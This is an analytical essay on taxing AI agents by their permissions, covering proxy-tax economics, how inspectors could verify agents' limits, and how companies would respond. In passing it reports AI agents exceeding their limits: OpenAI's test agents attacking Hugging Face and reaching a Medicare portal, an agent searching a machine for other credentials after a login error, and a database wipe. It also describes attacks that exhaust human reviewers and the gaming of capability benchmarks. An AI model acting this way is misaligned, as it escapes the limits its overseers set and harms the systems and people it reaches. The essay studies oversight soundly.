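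That last criticism is the best reason to look at permissions. The retailer's refund agent and an agent that can run any code on a power company's servers may use the same model, in which case they have the same training compute and a tax on compute would treat them the same. The tax also wouldn't give either company a reason to be careful. If a developer paid $10 million in tax on a training run and spread the cost over 10 billion hours of agent use, each hour would cost a tenth of a cent more, whether a clerk approved every action or nobody did.

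A law can cover an AI developer without covering what its agents do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

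### How economists judge a proxy

*Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) analyzes a tax that can't match the harm each person causes. In its example, drivers on a congested road slow others down by different amounts but all pay the same toll. The best uniform toll is an average of these harms, weighted by how strongly each driver's use of the road responds to the price.

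The best tax rate on agents depends on which companies would respond to it, as well as on the average damage. Suppose two groups of companies give their agents identical permissions, but each agent in one group does $2 of expected damage a day and each agent in the other does $10. If both groups respond equally to a tax, the best single rate is $6 a day. If the more dangerous group responds three times as strongly, the best rate is $8, because a higher tax mostly removes dangerous agents. If the less dangerous group responds three times as strongly, the best rate is $4, because a higher tax mostly removes agents that did little damage.

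*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) gives a test of how well a tax on a proxy for harm can work. The analyst finds the true external cost of each product and fits the straight line that best predicts this cost from the quantity the government can tax. The line's R², from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in harm that the proxy accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the best tax on the proxy would deliver. Both benefits are measured against a flat tax that charges every product the average harm, so an R² of zero means that the best tax on the proxy does no better than the flat tax, though it may still be better than no tax.

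The 2018 working-paper version applies the test to cars. American fuel-economy rules in effect tax a car by how much fuel it burns per mile, but its lifetime carbon emissions also depend on how far it is driven before it is scrapped, which varies a lot between models. Jacobsen and colleagues found an R² of 0.29, meaning the rules capture only about a quarter to a third of what a tax on lifetime emissions would achieve. Some crude proxies do much better. The rules still use test ratings from 1978, although the government has a more accurate test. The old ratings predict the new ones with an R² above 0.97.

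Taxing agents raises the same problem as car lifetimes. A car's emissions are its fuel use per mile multiplied by the miles it is driven, and the government taxes one of these factors. An agent's expected harm is plausibly something like its capability multiplied by its autonomy, and a government could tax either.

### Four deployments

As an invented example, suppose capability and autonomy can each be low (1) or high (3), expected harm in dollars a day is capability times autonomy, and there is one deployment for each of the four combinations.

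| Deployment | Capability | Autonomy | Harm | Flat tax | Best tax on autonomy | Best tax on both, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, supervised | 1 | 1 | $1 | $4 | $2 | $0 |
| Weak agent, left alone | 1 | 3 | $3 | $4 | $6 | $4 |
| Capable agent, supervised | 3 | 1 | $3 | $4 | $2 | $4 |
| Capable agent, left alone | 3 | 3 | $9 | $4 | $6 | $8 |

R² here is the share of the flat tax's squared error that another tax removes. The flat tax is wrong by $3, $1, $1 and $5, and the squares of these errors add up to 36. The tax on autonomy is wrong by $1, $3, $1 and $3, which gives 20, so it removes 44% of the squared error. A tax on capability also removes 44%, because the two factors affect harm in the same way. A tax that adds a charge for each factor is wrong by $1 every time, which gives 4, so it removes 89%. It can't reach 100% because harm comes from multiplying the factors and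 the tax only adds them.

The ranking changes when one factor varies more than the other. If autonomy takes the values 1 and 9 while capability stays at 1 and 3, autonomy explains 61% of the variation in risk, capability explains 24%, and an additive combination of the two explains 85%. Swapping the two ranges would swap the first two figures. In general, if the factors are independent, the better tax base is the one with the greater spread relative to its average.

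It isn't obvious whether autonomy or training compute varies more. Some parts of an agent's autonomy vary widely. One company runs a single copy while another runs 2,000, and one agent waits for approval after every step while another works all day. But Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil expect most real applications to stay within the three lowest of their five levels of allowed autonomy, which would narrow the range. Training compute varies a hundredfold between the EU's threshold and the leading models, though a hundred times more compute does not make a model a hundred times more dangerous.

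Autonomy and capability may not be independent either. If companies cap an agent's autonomy by its capability, as Zheng and colleagues do, no weak agent runs unsupervised, and the second deployment in the table disappears. Autonomy then explains 94% of the variation in harm and capability only 48%, because every agent with wide permissions is capable, but a capable agent may still have narrow permissions. If companies instead gave more freedom to better models, so that 80% of deployments were low on both factors or high on both, each factor would explain 76%. A government could then tax whichever was easier to measure, probably compute.

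### When the permissions mislead

A tax on autonomy can be too high for some agents and too low for others. A weak agent with wide permissions may threaten very little, because it would fail at tasks longer than a few steps, yet its tax in the table is twice the harm it causes. Weak agents can still do damage, however. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 was weak by the standards of late 2026, but deleting data takes access and hardly any skill. Deleting data is not loss of control in the stricter senses, though, and an agent would need considerable ability to resist removal from critical infrastructure.

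Capable agents can also exceed their permissions, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a capable agent with narrow permissions breaks out of them one time in ten, and then does as much harm as a capable agent left alone. Its expected harm rises from $3 to $3.60, and autonomy explains 39% of the variation while capability explains 53%. If such an agent always broke out, its expected harm would be $9, and autonomy would explain 2% of the variation and capability 96%.

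| What the example assumes | Autonomy alone | Capability alone | Both, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors range from 1 to 3 | 44% | 44% | 89% |
| Autonomy ranges from 1 to 9 | 61% | 24% | 85% |
| Nobody leaves a weak agent alone | 94% | 48% | 100% |
| Capable agents exceed narrow grants one time in ten | 39% | 53% | 92% |
| Capable agents always exceed narrow grants | 2% | 96% | 98% |

Whether autonomy predicts the risk better therefore depends a great deal on how reliably limits hold. While they hold, permissions predict much of the damage an agent can do. The more often agents get around them, the more the danger depends on the model alone. Stix and colleagues expect restrictions to become less effective as systems become more capable. If they are right, a tax on autonomy would fit the risk best in its early years and worst later, when the stakes were highest.

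Training compute would also score lower than the capability column suggests, because it is only a rough measure of capability. If compute accounted for half of the variation in capability and were unrelated to autonomy, the 44% in the first row would fall to 22%.

### Whether the conditions hold

The R² result depends on several assumptions, most of which hold less well for AI agents. One is that the tax doesn't change the harm per product. That may be roughly true of refund agents, but it is less true of agents that learn from one another or overwhelm a shared group of supervisors, because the harm from each agent then depends on how many others are running.

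Another assumption is that demand responds linearly to the tax over the relevant range. This is a fair approximation for small taxes. But if some deployments were a thousand times as dangerous as others, their ideal taxes would differ by the same factor, and no approximation around a typical price would cover them all.

The result also depends on the tax being right on average. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that even an excellent proxy, such as the old fuel ratings, can cause substantial losses if the government ignores a bias shared by all the ratings. The average harm of an agent is uncertain enough to make such a mistake likely, and R² would not reveal it.

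The remaining assumption is that the errors in the tax are unrelated to how easily companies switch products or how strongly they respond to each product's price. This assumption probably fails, which affects the comparison. A company that wants to pay less tax can keep its model and tighten the permissions, or keep the permissions and choose a different model. Suppose half of the companies that give up one of the four deployments above keep the same model and change its permissions, while the other half stop using agents. The best-fit tax on autonomy would then capture 63% of the ideal tax's advantage over a flat tax, instead of 44%. The tax on capability would capture 21%, because it charges the same for either set of permissions and so gives companies no reason to tighten them. If companies found it easier to swap models than to change permissions, the two figures would be reversed.

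Jacobsen and colleagues describe this bias in general terms. R² understates the benefit of taxing a proxy when close substitutes have similar tax errors, and overstates it when they have similar amounts of the proxy. Training compute is an extreme case of the overstatement, because two setups of one model have identical training compute.

Their model also treats a product's attributes as fixed and leaves out technological change. A corrective tax on permissions is meant to change how companies design their agents, and over several years those changes could matter more than anything the R² captures. For example, a tax on long gaps between checkpoints might prompt someone to develop a quicker way to review an agent's work. A tax on compute might lead developers to find more efficient training methods, which would cut their bills without making the models any safer.

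A useful proxy can also have a very low R². If one company in 1,000 causes all the danger, a rule that flags 100 of the 1,000, always including the dangerous one, narrows an inspector's search tenfold, but its R² is only 0.9%. Compute's good record as a filter therefore doesn't justify taxing it, and the same caution applies to autonomy if most of the danger comes from a few unusual deployments.

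With real data, the test would be simple to run. Jacobsen and colleagues show that random errors in the harm figures lower R² in proportion to the noise. If half of the variation in recorded harm were noise, a true R² of 44% would appear as 22%. The R² values for autonomy and compute would fall by the same proportion, so their ranking would not change. Non-random errors would be more serious. For instance, if companies hid losses caused by agents they had left unsupervised, autonomy would look safer than it is.

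### Taxing measured capability

A government could base the tax on test results instead of compute. METR, the nonprofit that compiled the catalogue of incidents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

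Measuring capability by time horizon would avoid several of the problems with compute. The test result would reflect improvements from fine-tuning or distillation, as well as the tools and software around the model. A time horizon can also be compared directly with the time an agent works between checkpoints. An agent with a one-hour horizon may not do much more harm in 24 unwatched hours than in two, because it will probably have gone off course within the first two. If harm depended only on the smaller of autonomy and capability, then in the four-deployment example each would explain 33% of the variation in harm and their sum 67%, so neither would be a good tax base alone.

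Taxing measured capability has the same drawbacks that led regulators to use compute. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler point out that a developer could adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing its capabilities very much. A developer that owed $1 million in tax for every hour of time horizon would have a reason to submit a model that did badly on the test but well for customers. Faivre and Cen see a similar weakness in tax relief for AI systems that score well on safety benchmarks, since companies may satisfy the test while the underlying risk hardly changes.

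A time horizon also measures only how long a task the model can finish, not whether it stays within limits, and two models with equal horizons may differ greatly in their skill at breaking into computers. A tax based on horizons would need frequent adjustment. If horizons doubled every four months, a tax at a fixed rate per hour of horizon would rise eightfold in a year, and nobody knows whether the danger would rise as fast.

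### Combining the bases

Capability and autonomy each leave out risks that the other covers, so it makes sense to use both. Faivre and Cen would tax close to the user when harm grows with use, and tax the producer when harm comes from production itself. Loss of control could arise either way, because a deployer may grant an agent too much autonomy, or a developer's own agents may escape during a test before any customer has them.

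The simplest combination is two separate taxes, one on developers for capability or compute and one on deployers for permissions. Neither taxpayer would need to know anything about the other. But if harm is the product of capability and autonomy, adding the two taxes together charges too little for the most dangerous deployments. It can also charge too little for the least dangerous ones. In the example where autonomy ranges from 1 to 9, the best-fitting sum would give the weak, supervised agent a subsidy of $3 a day, although it does $1 of harm. A legislature would presumably set that charge to zero and accept a slightly worse fit.

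The alternative is a single tax on the deployer's permissions, with a rate set by the model's capability. Officials might sort models into classes and charge a deployer three times as much for the same permissions if its model is in a higher class. In the four-deployment example, this tax would explain all of the variation in harm, but only because the example assumes that harm is capability multiplied by autonomy. The result also depends on classifying models correctly. The share explained would fall to 80% if tests put one model in ten into the wrong class, and to 58% if they misplaced one in four, which is still more than the 44% explained by autonomy alone.

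Compute could still be used in such a scheme to decide which models need testing. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with evaluations for regulation, and also with the number of users, to cover widely used models as well as powerful ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* mentions thresholds based on both compute and test results as a possible improvement on either alone. None of these proposals is a tax or includes permissions. A tax that combined permissions with these measures would make every deployer's bill depend on how officials had classified someone else's model.

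These figures all assume that the government can measure each quantity correctly, which is clearly easier for compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while information about how people use a model may track risk well but be hard to collect. In the first version of the example, if inspectors confused low and high autonomy in a quarter of deployments, a tax on autonomy alone would explain 11% of the variation in harm instead of 44%. A tax on perfectly measured compute would also explain 11% if compute accounted for a quarter of the variation in capability.

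## Could a tax authority verify what an agent was allowed to do?

Tax authorities check wages by comparing what each worker declares with payroll records sent by the employer. Economists call this third-party reporting. It costs little because employers already keep those records to pay their staff, and it is hard to defeat because a worker who wants to hide wages needs the employer's help. If nobody outside the retailer held a record of its refund agent's limits, a tax authority taxing those limits would have to rely on the retailer's own account of them.

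### What the Danish audits found

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment in Denmark that measured how much third-party reports matter. The experiment used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and left the other half alone. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves got letters threatening an audit.

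*Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an earlier version of the study, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that someone else had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that people evaded about 2% overall. The audits and letters made people declare more self-reported income but did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties had reported. The 37% is probably too low, since auditors can't find everything.

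A tax on permissions that relied on deployers' own returns would be harder to enforce than Denmark's tax on self-reported income. An auditor who suspects a shopkeeper of hiding sales can check stock purchases and bank deposits, but an unused permission doesn't appear in any such records. If the retailer declares a $50 refund limit when the true limit is $5,000, its books won't show the difference until the agent pays out more than $50.

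Third-party reporting also works best when the third party has a reason to be accurate. An employer that understates wages understates its costs too, so it pays more tax on its profits. A company that hosts agents for customers has no such reason to report the number of approval checkpoints correctly. It will hear complaints only from customers whose checkpoints it undercounts.

### Who already keeps the records

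Some of the best records are of an agent's access to tools. When an agent uses another company's service, such as an email provider, that service usually issues it an access token (unrelated to the tokens language models process). This is a digital pass that the agent presents with each request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth, the standard behind many of these passes. OAuth is also the main way of authorising agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside software. Such a pass can list what its holder may do and when it expires. The email provider therefore has its own record of what it let the retailer's agent do, even if the agent never sent an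 email.

In the retailer's cloud account, the cloud company's access-control system lists what each account may do. The system uses that same list to accept or refuse requests, so the list can't easily differ from the limits it enforces. An inspector would still need to know what each tool does, because "may call the refund service" could allow refunds of up to $50 or up to $5,000.

The best record of how much an agent may spend belongs to a bank that issues it a payment card with a daily limit. The bank tracks the limit because it could lose money if the customer overspent, and the limit stays on record even on days when the agent buys nothing. Signed spending mandates, such as those of the AP2 standard, also contain a budget, and the signature would reveal any later change to it. But if the agent shows a mandate only when it buys something, unused mandates never reach the payment network,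 and no single shop sees the total. A user who signs ten mandates of $1,000, each for a different shop, has granted $10,000 of authority, but each shop knows of only $1,000. A tax authority would therefore have to require people to register a mandate when they sign it.

Neither a card nor a mandate helps with refunds, because they come out of the retailer's ordinary account. If that account holds $2 million, the bank would allow refunds up to the full amount. The $50 limit exists only in the retailer's software.

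Companies that host agents are well placed to record the time between checkpoints. Anthropic doesn't bill for the time an agent waits for a person, so it has to separate waiting from working. This gives it a weak reason to be accurate. At 8 cents an hour, Anthropic would lose about a seventh of a cent by recording a one-minute wait that never happened, while the extra checkpoint could halve the customer's tax.

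The same hosts bill for each running copy, so they can count concurrent instances. Model providers usually cap how many calls a customer may make per minute, which gives a rough upper limit on the number of copies. If the retailer may make 1,000 calls a minute and each copy makes about ten, at most about 100 copies can work at once. Counting copies from the calls is harder. Anthropic could not reliably link calls to one another in its study of agents' autonomy, and if a retailer spread its copies over three providers, each would see only some of them.

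### Telling an agent from a person

A list of accounts helps an inspector only if it shows which accounts agents are using. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, describes several common habits that hide this. People share their passwords with agents. Programmers run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which gives the agents access to everything the programmers can reach. Others give an agent a long-lived key that lets anyone who holds it use a service, often without limits on what the holder can do there.

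Suppose a programmer with access to a company's live systems lends her account to a coding agent. Under the definition based on enforced limits, the agent has all her permissions and should carry a high tax. But the access-control system lists one employee and no agents, so a tax calculated from that list would be zero.

NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it. Software companies are building registries of agents along these lines. Newer technical standards would make the records more useful for a tax. Rich Authorization Requests let an access token describe a specific action in detail instead of opening a whole service. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to preserve the original limits when one agent hands work to another. Consumer agents are further behind. Online shops can struggle to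 tell an agent from its owner when it logs in with the owner's password, and work on binding an agent's credentials to a person is at an early stage.

US standards work moved slowly through 2026. The February concept paper raised the questions of how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict what it will do, how to tie an agent to the person who approves its actions, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. A tax inspector would have much the same questions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST (2026) finished its guidance on protecting access tokens from misuse on 15 September. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out principles for systems that manage agents' identities. In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still collecting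 comments and had not yet drafted a description of its demonstration project, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Booth and colleagues limited that project at first to agents inside companies, where the company can see and control the systems involved, and put off agents that arrive from untrusted outsiders. Its results will also be optional, as NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promises voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that the software layer that handles identity and access "is still maturing in its use and deployment", and that users expect more detailed control from it than anyone has built.

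A tax could speed this up by charging a high default rate for any agent without its own account. Deployers would save money by giving each agent an account, because they would then pay according to the agent's real limits.

### An audit designed for tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a different AI tax, a surcharge on the language-model tokens a developer sells, and a way to audit it. At 10%, a developer that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The cloud company whose computers run the model would check the tax in up to three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed.

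1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company keeps its own count of tokens without looking inside the model, and the tax authority compares this with the developer's count.
2. If the counts can't settle the matter, the developer pays a norm-based rate, a standard amount that reflects average use for that kind of model. Irwin and colleagues cite Norway as a country that has used norms of this kind against tax evasion.
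3. In a white-box audit, the developer has to show outside auditors how its model generated the tokens.

Irwin and colleagues want the third stage only as a backstop because it exposes trade secrets, but they concede that it is the only stage that would work today. An outside auditor can't be sure how many tokens a text contains, because software can split the same text in several valid ways. The developer might also have swapped in a cheaper model or used hidden reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. Nobody has yet developed the method that the norms require for tracking average use by model and language. If auditors can't yet verify token counts, they will probably have more trouble verifying permissions.

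The black-box stage is poorly suited to checking permissions because it counts things that happened. If the largest of the agent's 9,000 refunds was $80, the records show only that its limit is at least $80. An inspector could instead test whether the system would accept a refund of a given size from the agent, without sending any money. Finding a whole-dollar limit between $0 and $10,000 would take at most 14 tests, since each one halves the remaining range. But a limit that depends on the customer, the hour and the amount already paid that day would take many more. Testing also finds only the permissions the inspector thinks to check, so it might miss the power to switch off monitoring.

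Norms carry over better if they are set near the top of the range of scores. Irwin and colleagues would base them on averages, which would let deployers with broad permissions pay less by staying silent. Suppose four deployers have true scores of 20, 100, 200 and 400 points. The average is 180, so the first two would prove their scores and the other two would say nothing and be taxed on 180. If the government then reset the norm to 300, the average of the two silent deployers, the third would prove its score too. Only the fourth would be left, and the next norm would be 400. A government could skip these rounds by starting with a high norm. Every deployer with narrower permissions would then have a reason to produce evidence, and the authority would have to examine only that evidence.

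A tax authority would probably start with white-box inspection to verify an agent's permissions. An inspector can see most of what the agent may do by reading its access-control list, harness settings and payment limits, without access to the model itself. Cihon and colleagues' trial suggests, though, that inspectors may read the same code differently.

The choice of auditor is harder to copy. Large cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it trains or runs a model, which is a good start for a token count. But they have no reason to know what the retailer's payment processor would accept if another company owns that system. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, so no tax would be due on a chatbot that one business sells to another. A tax on permissions would fall mostly on businesses, and it would have thousands of taxpayers of every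 size rather than the few large ones a token tax has.

### Certificates and passports

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, its tools and the setting it works in. A tax authority could then read the certificate instead of the code. But if deployers chose and paid the certifiers, a certifier known for low grades would attract more customers, and the tax would add another reason to seek low grades.

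A certificate also goes out of date as soon as the deployer connects a new tool. It would last longer if it covered only a limit on what the agent can do. The certifier would confirm that the payment system rejects any unapproved refund above $50 and that nobody can raise that figure without a new certificate. The retailer could then change anything within the limit as often as it liked.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different document, the Autonomous Economic Activity Passport, for every software agent or robot above a certain size. Its eight fields are an identifier, the legal owner, the jurisdiction, the type of task, the energy and computing used, the output, a safety classification and the origin of the model. The machine would have no legal status, and everything it did would count as its owner's activity. Syed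 and colleagues designed the passport for a tax on the value that automation adds, so it records what the machine produced and for whom.

None of the eight fields lists the agent's permissions. The safety classification is the closest, but it would put the $50 agent and the $5,000 agent in the same class unless it included their limits. Fields for tools, spending limit, longest gap between checkpoints and number of copies would be fairly easy to add. The size threshold would also need to change, because for software it depends on computing power, and an agent that can move $1 million may use very little.

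Syed and colleagues want tamper-resistant logs so that owners can't rewrite a passport's history. This protects an entry only after someone has made it. If the retailer enters a limit of $50 on the first day but the payment system accepts $5,000, the log will preserve the wrong limit. The owner field is probably the most useful part of the passport for a tax on permissions, since the authority would know whom to bill.

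### Inspectors inside the developers

When a developer tests its own models, no one outside the company may have records of what the agents were allowed to do. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied the models, ran the test, chose the restrictions and kept most of the records of what the agents could do. The closest equivalent to a tax inspector in such a case is an external assessor working inside the company.

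In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

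Banks are legally required to let examiners in, but the assessors have access only because the companies agreed to it. A tax authority would need a legal right to the same access, including to projects outside the agreed scope. It would also have to keep what it learned secret, as tax authorities generally do. The assessors' work is valuable partly because they publish it, so the same people could hardly do both jobs.

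Resident inspectors make sense only for a handful of developers, because at six per company, 10,000 deployers would need 60,000 inspectors. Even at a developer, inspectors would depend heavily on what the company's own systems recorded. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had reached the Australian Medicare portal, and an inspector reading the same logs might not have noticed sooner.

### What would stay out of sight

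Human review is the hardest thing to verify. An agent platform can record that the agent paused for 20 seconds and then received an approval, but not whether a clerk spent that time reading the order or a program waited and pressed the button for her. The platform could also miss real review. If a clerk carefully checked every refund in a spreadsheet before the money left, the platform would record an agent that never paused for approval.

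Requiring each approver to sign with her own key would show who approved what and when, but not whether she paid attention. NIST warns that agents which ask too often teach people to click "allow" by reflex, much as attackers wear people down by sending login requests until they accept one. A tax that rewarded frequent checkpoints would increase the number of approval requests. An inspector could measure attention directly by planting errors, though this would take some staff time. A clerk who catches nine in ten wrong refunds will catch at least 15 of 20 planted ones about 99% of the time, while a clerk who approves everything will catch none.

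Self-hosted agents are a bigger gap. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider counts its use, and Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. They suggest monitoring hardware through an international register of advanced chips and through trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can produce a signed statement of what software ran there. The register would show who could run a large model, but not what the model was free to do.

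A tax authority could verify more from signed statements if they covered the harness and its settings as well as the model. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls with hardware monitoring of an agent's identity, authority and access, but the hardware part is optional. A statement from one machine also can't rule out that the owner uses a second machine that produces none. Outside services would still have some records of a self-hosted agent, since the email provider issues it a pass and the bank issues it a card. An agent that only runs code on its owner's computers might leave no record with anyone else.

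Settings can also change between inspections. Suppose the retailer's limit is $50 all day except for five minutes, when it is $5,000. An inspector who checked once at a random time would have a 1 in 288 chance of seeing the higher limit, and one who checked at a random time every day for a year would have a 72% chance of seeing it at least once. A time-weighted average would be little better as a tax base, because it would be only $67 even though the agent could pay out $5,000 at a time during those five minutes.

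A log that records each change would solve this, and Shajari describes a system that could provide one. It assigns a version number, which he calls an epoch, to the agent's current authority and raises the number whenever that authority changes. If software approves a trade under epoch 41 and the limits tighten before the trade goes out, the system blocks the trade because the current epoch is 42. If the log listed the date and limits for each epoch, an inspector would have a full history of the agent's authority. Shajari has tested the design only against a simulated broker.

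His work also shows why the settings change so often. An agent's authority may need to shrink even if the agent hasn't changed, for instance when a market crash invalidates the tests that justified letting it trade alone. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and memory as they work. Shajari distinguishes the ceiling an owner sets from the narrower authority in force at a given moment. Taxing the ceiling would be far simpler because it rarely changes, but the owner would get no tax credit for software that tightens the limits when conditions become dangerous.

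### Secrecy and paperwork

A complete list of what a company's agents may do would show a thief which agents can move money, how much, and when nobody is watching. The underlying configuration files and logs would be even more dangerous to collect, because according to NIST people often leave working keys and access tokens unprotected in them. A tax office that held such files from thousands of companies would become a major target for thieves.

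Each deployer could instead file only its totals and a digital fingerprint of its settings file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A thief could learn nothing useful from the code. If the authority later audits the deployer, it can ask for the file and check that it matches the filed fingerprint. It would still have to test whether the deployer's systems had enforced those settings.

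Compliance costs would be highest, relative to the tax owed, for the least dangerous agents. At the invented rate of 10 cents a point, the coding agent in the earlier example would owe $7,300 a year and the read-only chatbot $730. If an annual review cost $5,000 for each agent, it would cost about two-thirds of the coding agent's tax and almost seven times the chatbot's. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. Company size is the wrong test for a tax on permissions, because a three-person firm can run an agent with access to other companies' live systems. It would be better to exempt agents with narrow permissions, such as those that only read public pages, although someone would still have to check that an exempt agent qualified.

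The reporting companies would have costs too. Banks already send tax authorities information about their customers, and a card limit would be one more field. But agent platforms and model providers would have to build reporting systems and tell their customers about the reporting, which might lead some customers to switch to self-hosted models.

The table sets out how far existing records could support the tax.

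| Quantity | Who holds a record | How easily an inspector could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and code execution | Cloud access-control systems; outside services that issue access tokens | Fairly easily, if the agent has its own account | Agents that use a person's account or a shared key |
| Money | Banks and card issuers; payment networks that handle signed mandates | Easily for card limits; with difficulty for limits set in a company's own software | Unused mandates, and payments from a company's ordinary account |
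| Time between checkpoints | Agent platforms | Easily for the length of the gap; with great difficulty for whether a person reviewed anything | Reviews that happen off the platform, and approvals that nobody thought about |
| Concurrent instances | Agent platforms, cloud hosts and model providers | Fairly easily for hosted copies; less easily for the number allowed | Self-hosted copies, and fleets spread over several providers |

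## How would companies change their behaviour to pay less?

Companies can lower a tax on permissions without making their agents safer. Suppose the retailer's agent may refund up to $5,000 on its own, and the tax is 20 cents a year for each dollar of that limit, or $1,000. The agent's largest refund so far is $80, so the retailer could cut the limit to $80 and owe $16, and one wrong refund could then cost it at most $80. Or it could keep the $5,000 limit and tell a clerk to click "approve" on every refund without looking. That would cut the tax to zero, but the agent could still send $5,000 to the wrong person.

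### Changes that make agents safer

Unused permissions are the easiest to give up, since nobody misses them until something unusual happens. Lower spending limits create a little more work, because a person has to handle the occasional large refund. Companies could also get rid of keys and passwords that never expire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and, instead of asking for help, began searching the computer's settings for other keys. Such an agent would find fewer keys if each one expired when the task that needed it ended. The daily charge suggested earlier would give companies a reason to set this up.

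Software developers seem willing to accept such limits in exchange for fewer interruptions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that 82% of the 107 practitioners who answered survey questions about permissions were more likely to grant a request when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents whose actions people could limit, see or undo.

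More frequent checkpoints would also make agents safer if the people at them paid attention.

### Approvals that nobody thinks about

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

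Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, so people at work may do better. Surveys by university researchers still found that inattention was common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, and so did 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical harm did this more often than others. Salerno and colleagues found that 34% of practitioners had become less careful about requests over time and 21% approved by default, and one complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

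People outside the software industry behave much the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. Another group first wrote standing rules and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so their assistants would have looked well supervised on a tax return. When the assistant did ask about an action outside its task, they approved it 67% of the time.

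A tax on the time between checkpoints would reward companies for adding approval prompts, which may make each prompt less useful. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, one of them dangerous, and a clerk must approve them all. If she catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she has a 6.5% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If the software sent her only the 40 riskiest actions, and the dangerous one was among them, her chance would be 17%. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. A law could therefore give credit for only a limited number of approvals per person per hour.

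Someone could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An agent that had escaped its limits might do the same.

### Software that approves software

The obvious way to save on clerks is to use a second AI system as the approver. Since August 2026, this has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's Claude Code plans. The reviewer lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports, from the company's own figures, that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews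 and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the reviewer interrupts people less often, but not whether it blocks the right actions.

If the definition of autonomy counted only human approvals, the 93% of Cursor chats without an interruption would have no checkpoints, and their users would owe more tax than people who repeatedly click "approve". On Anthropic's evidence, this would tax the safer arrangement more heavily. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%.

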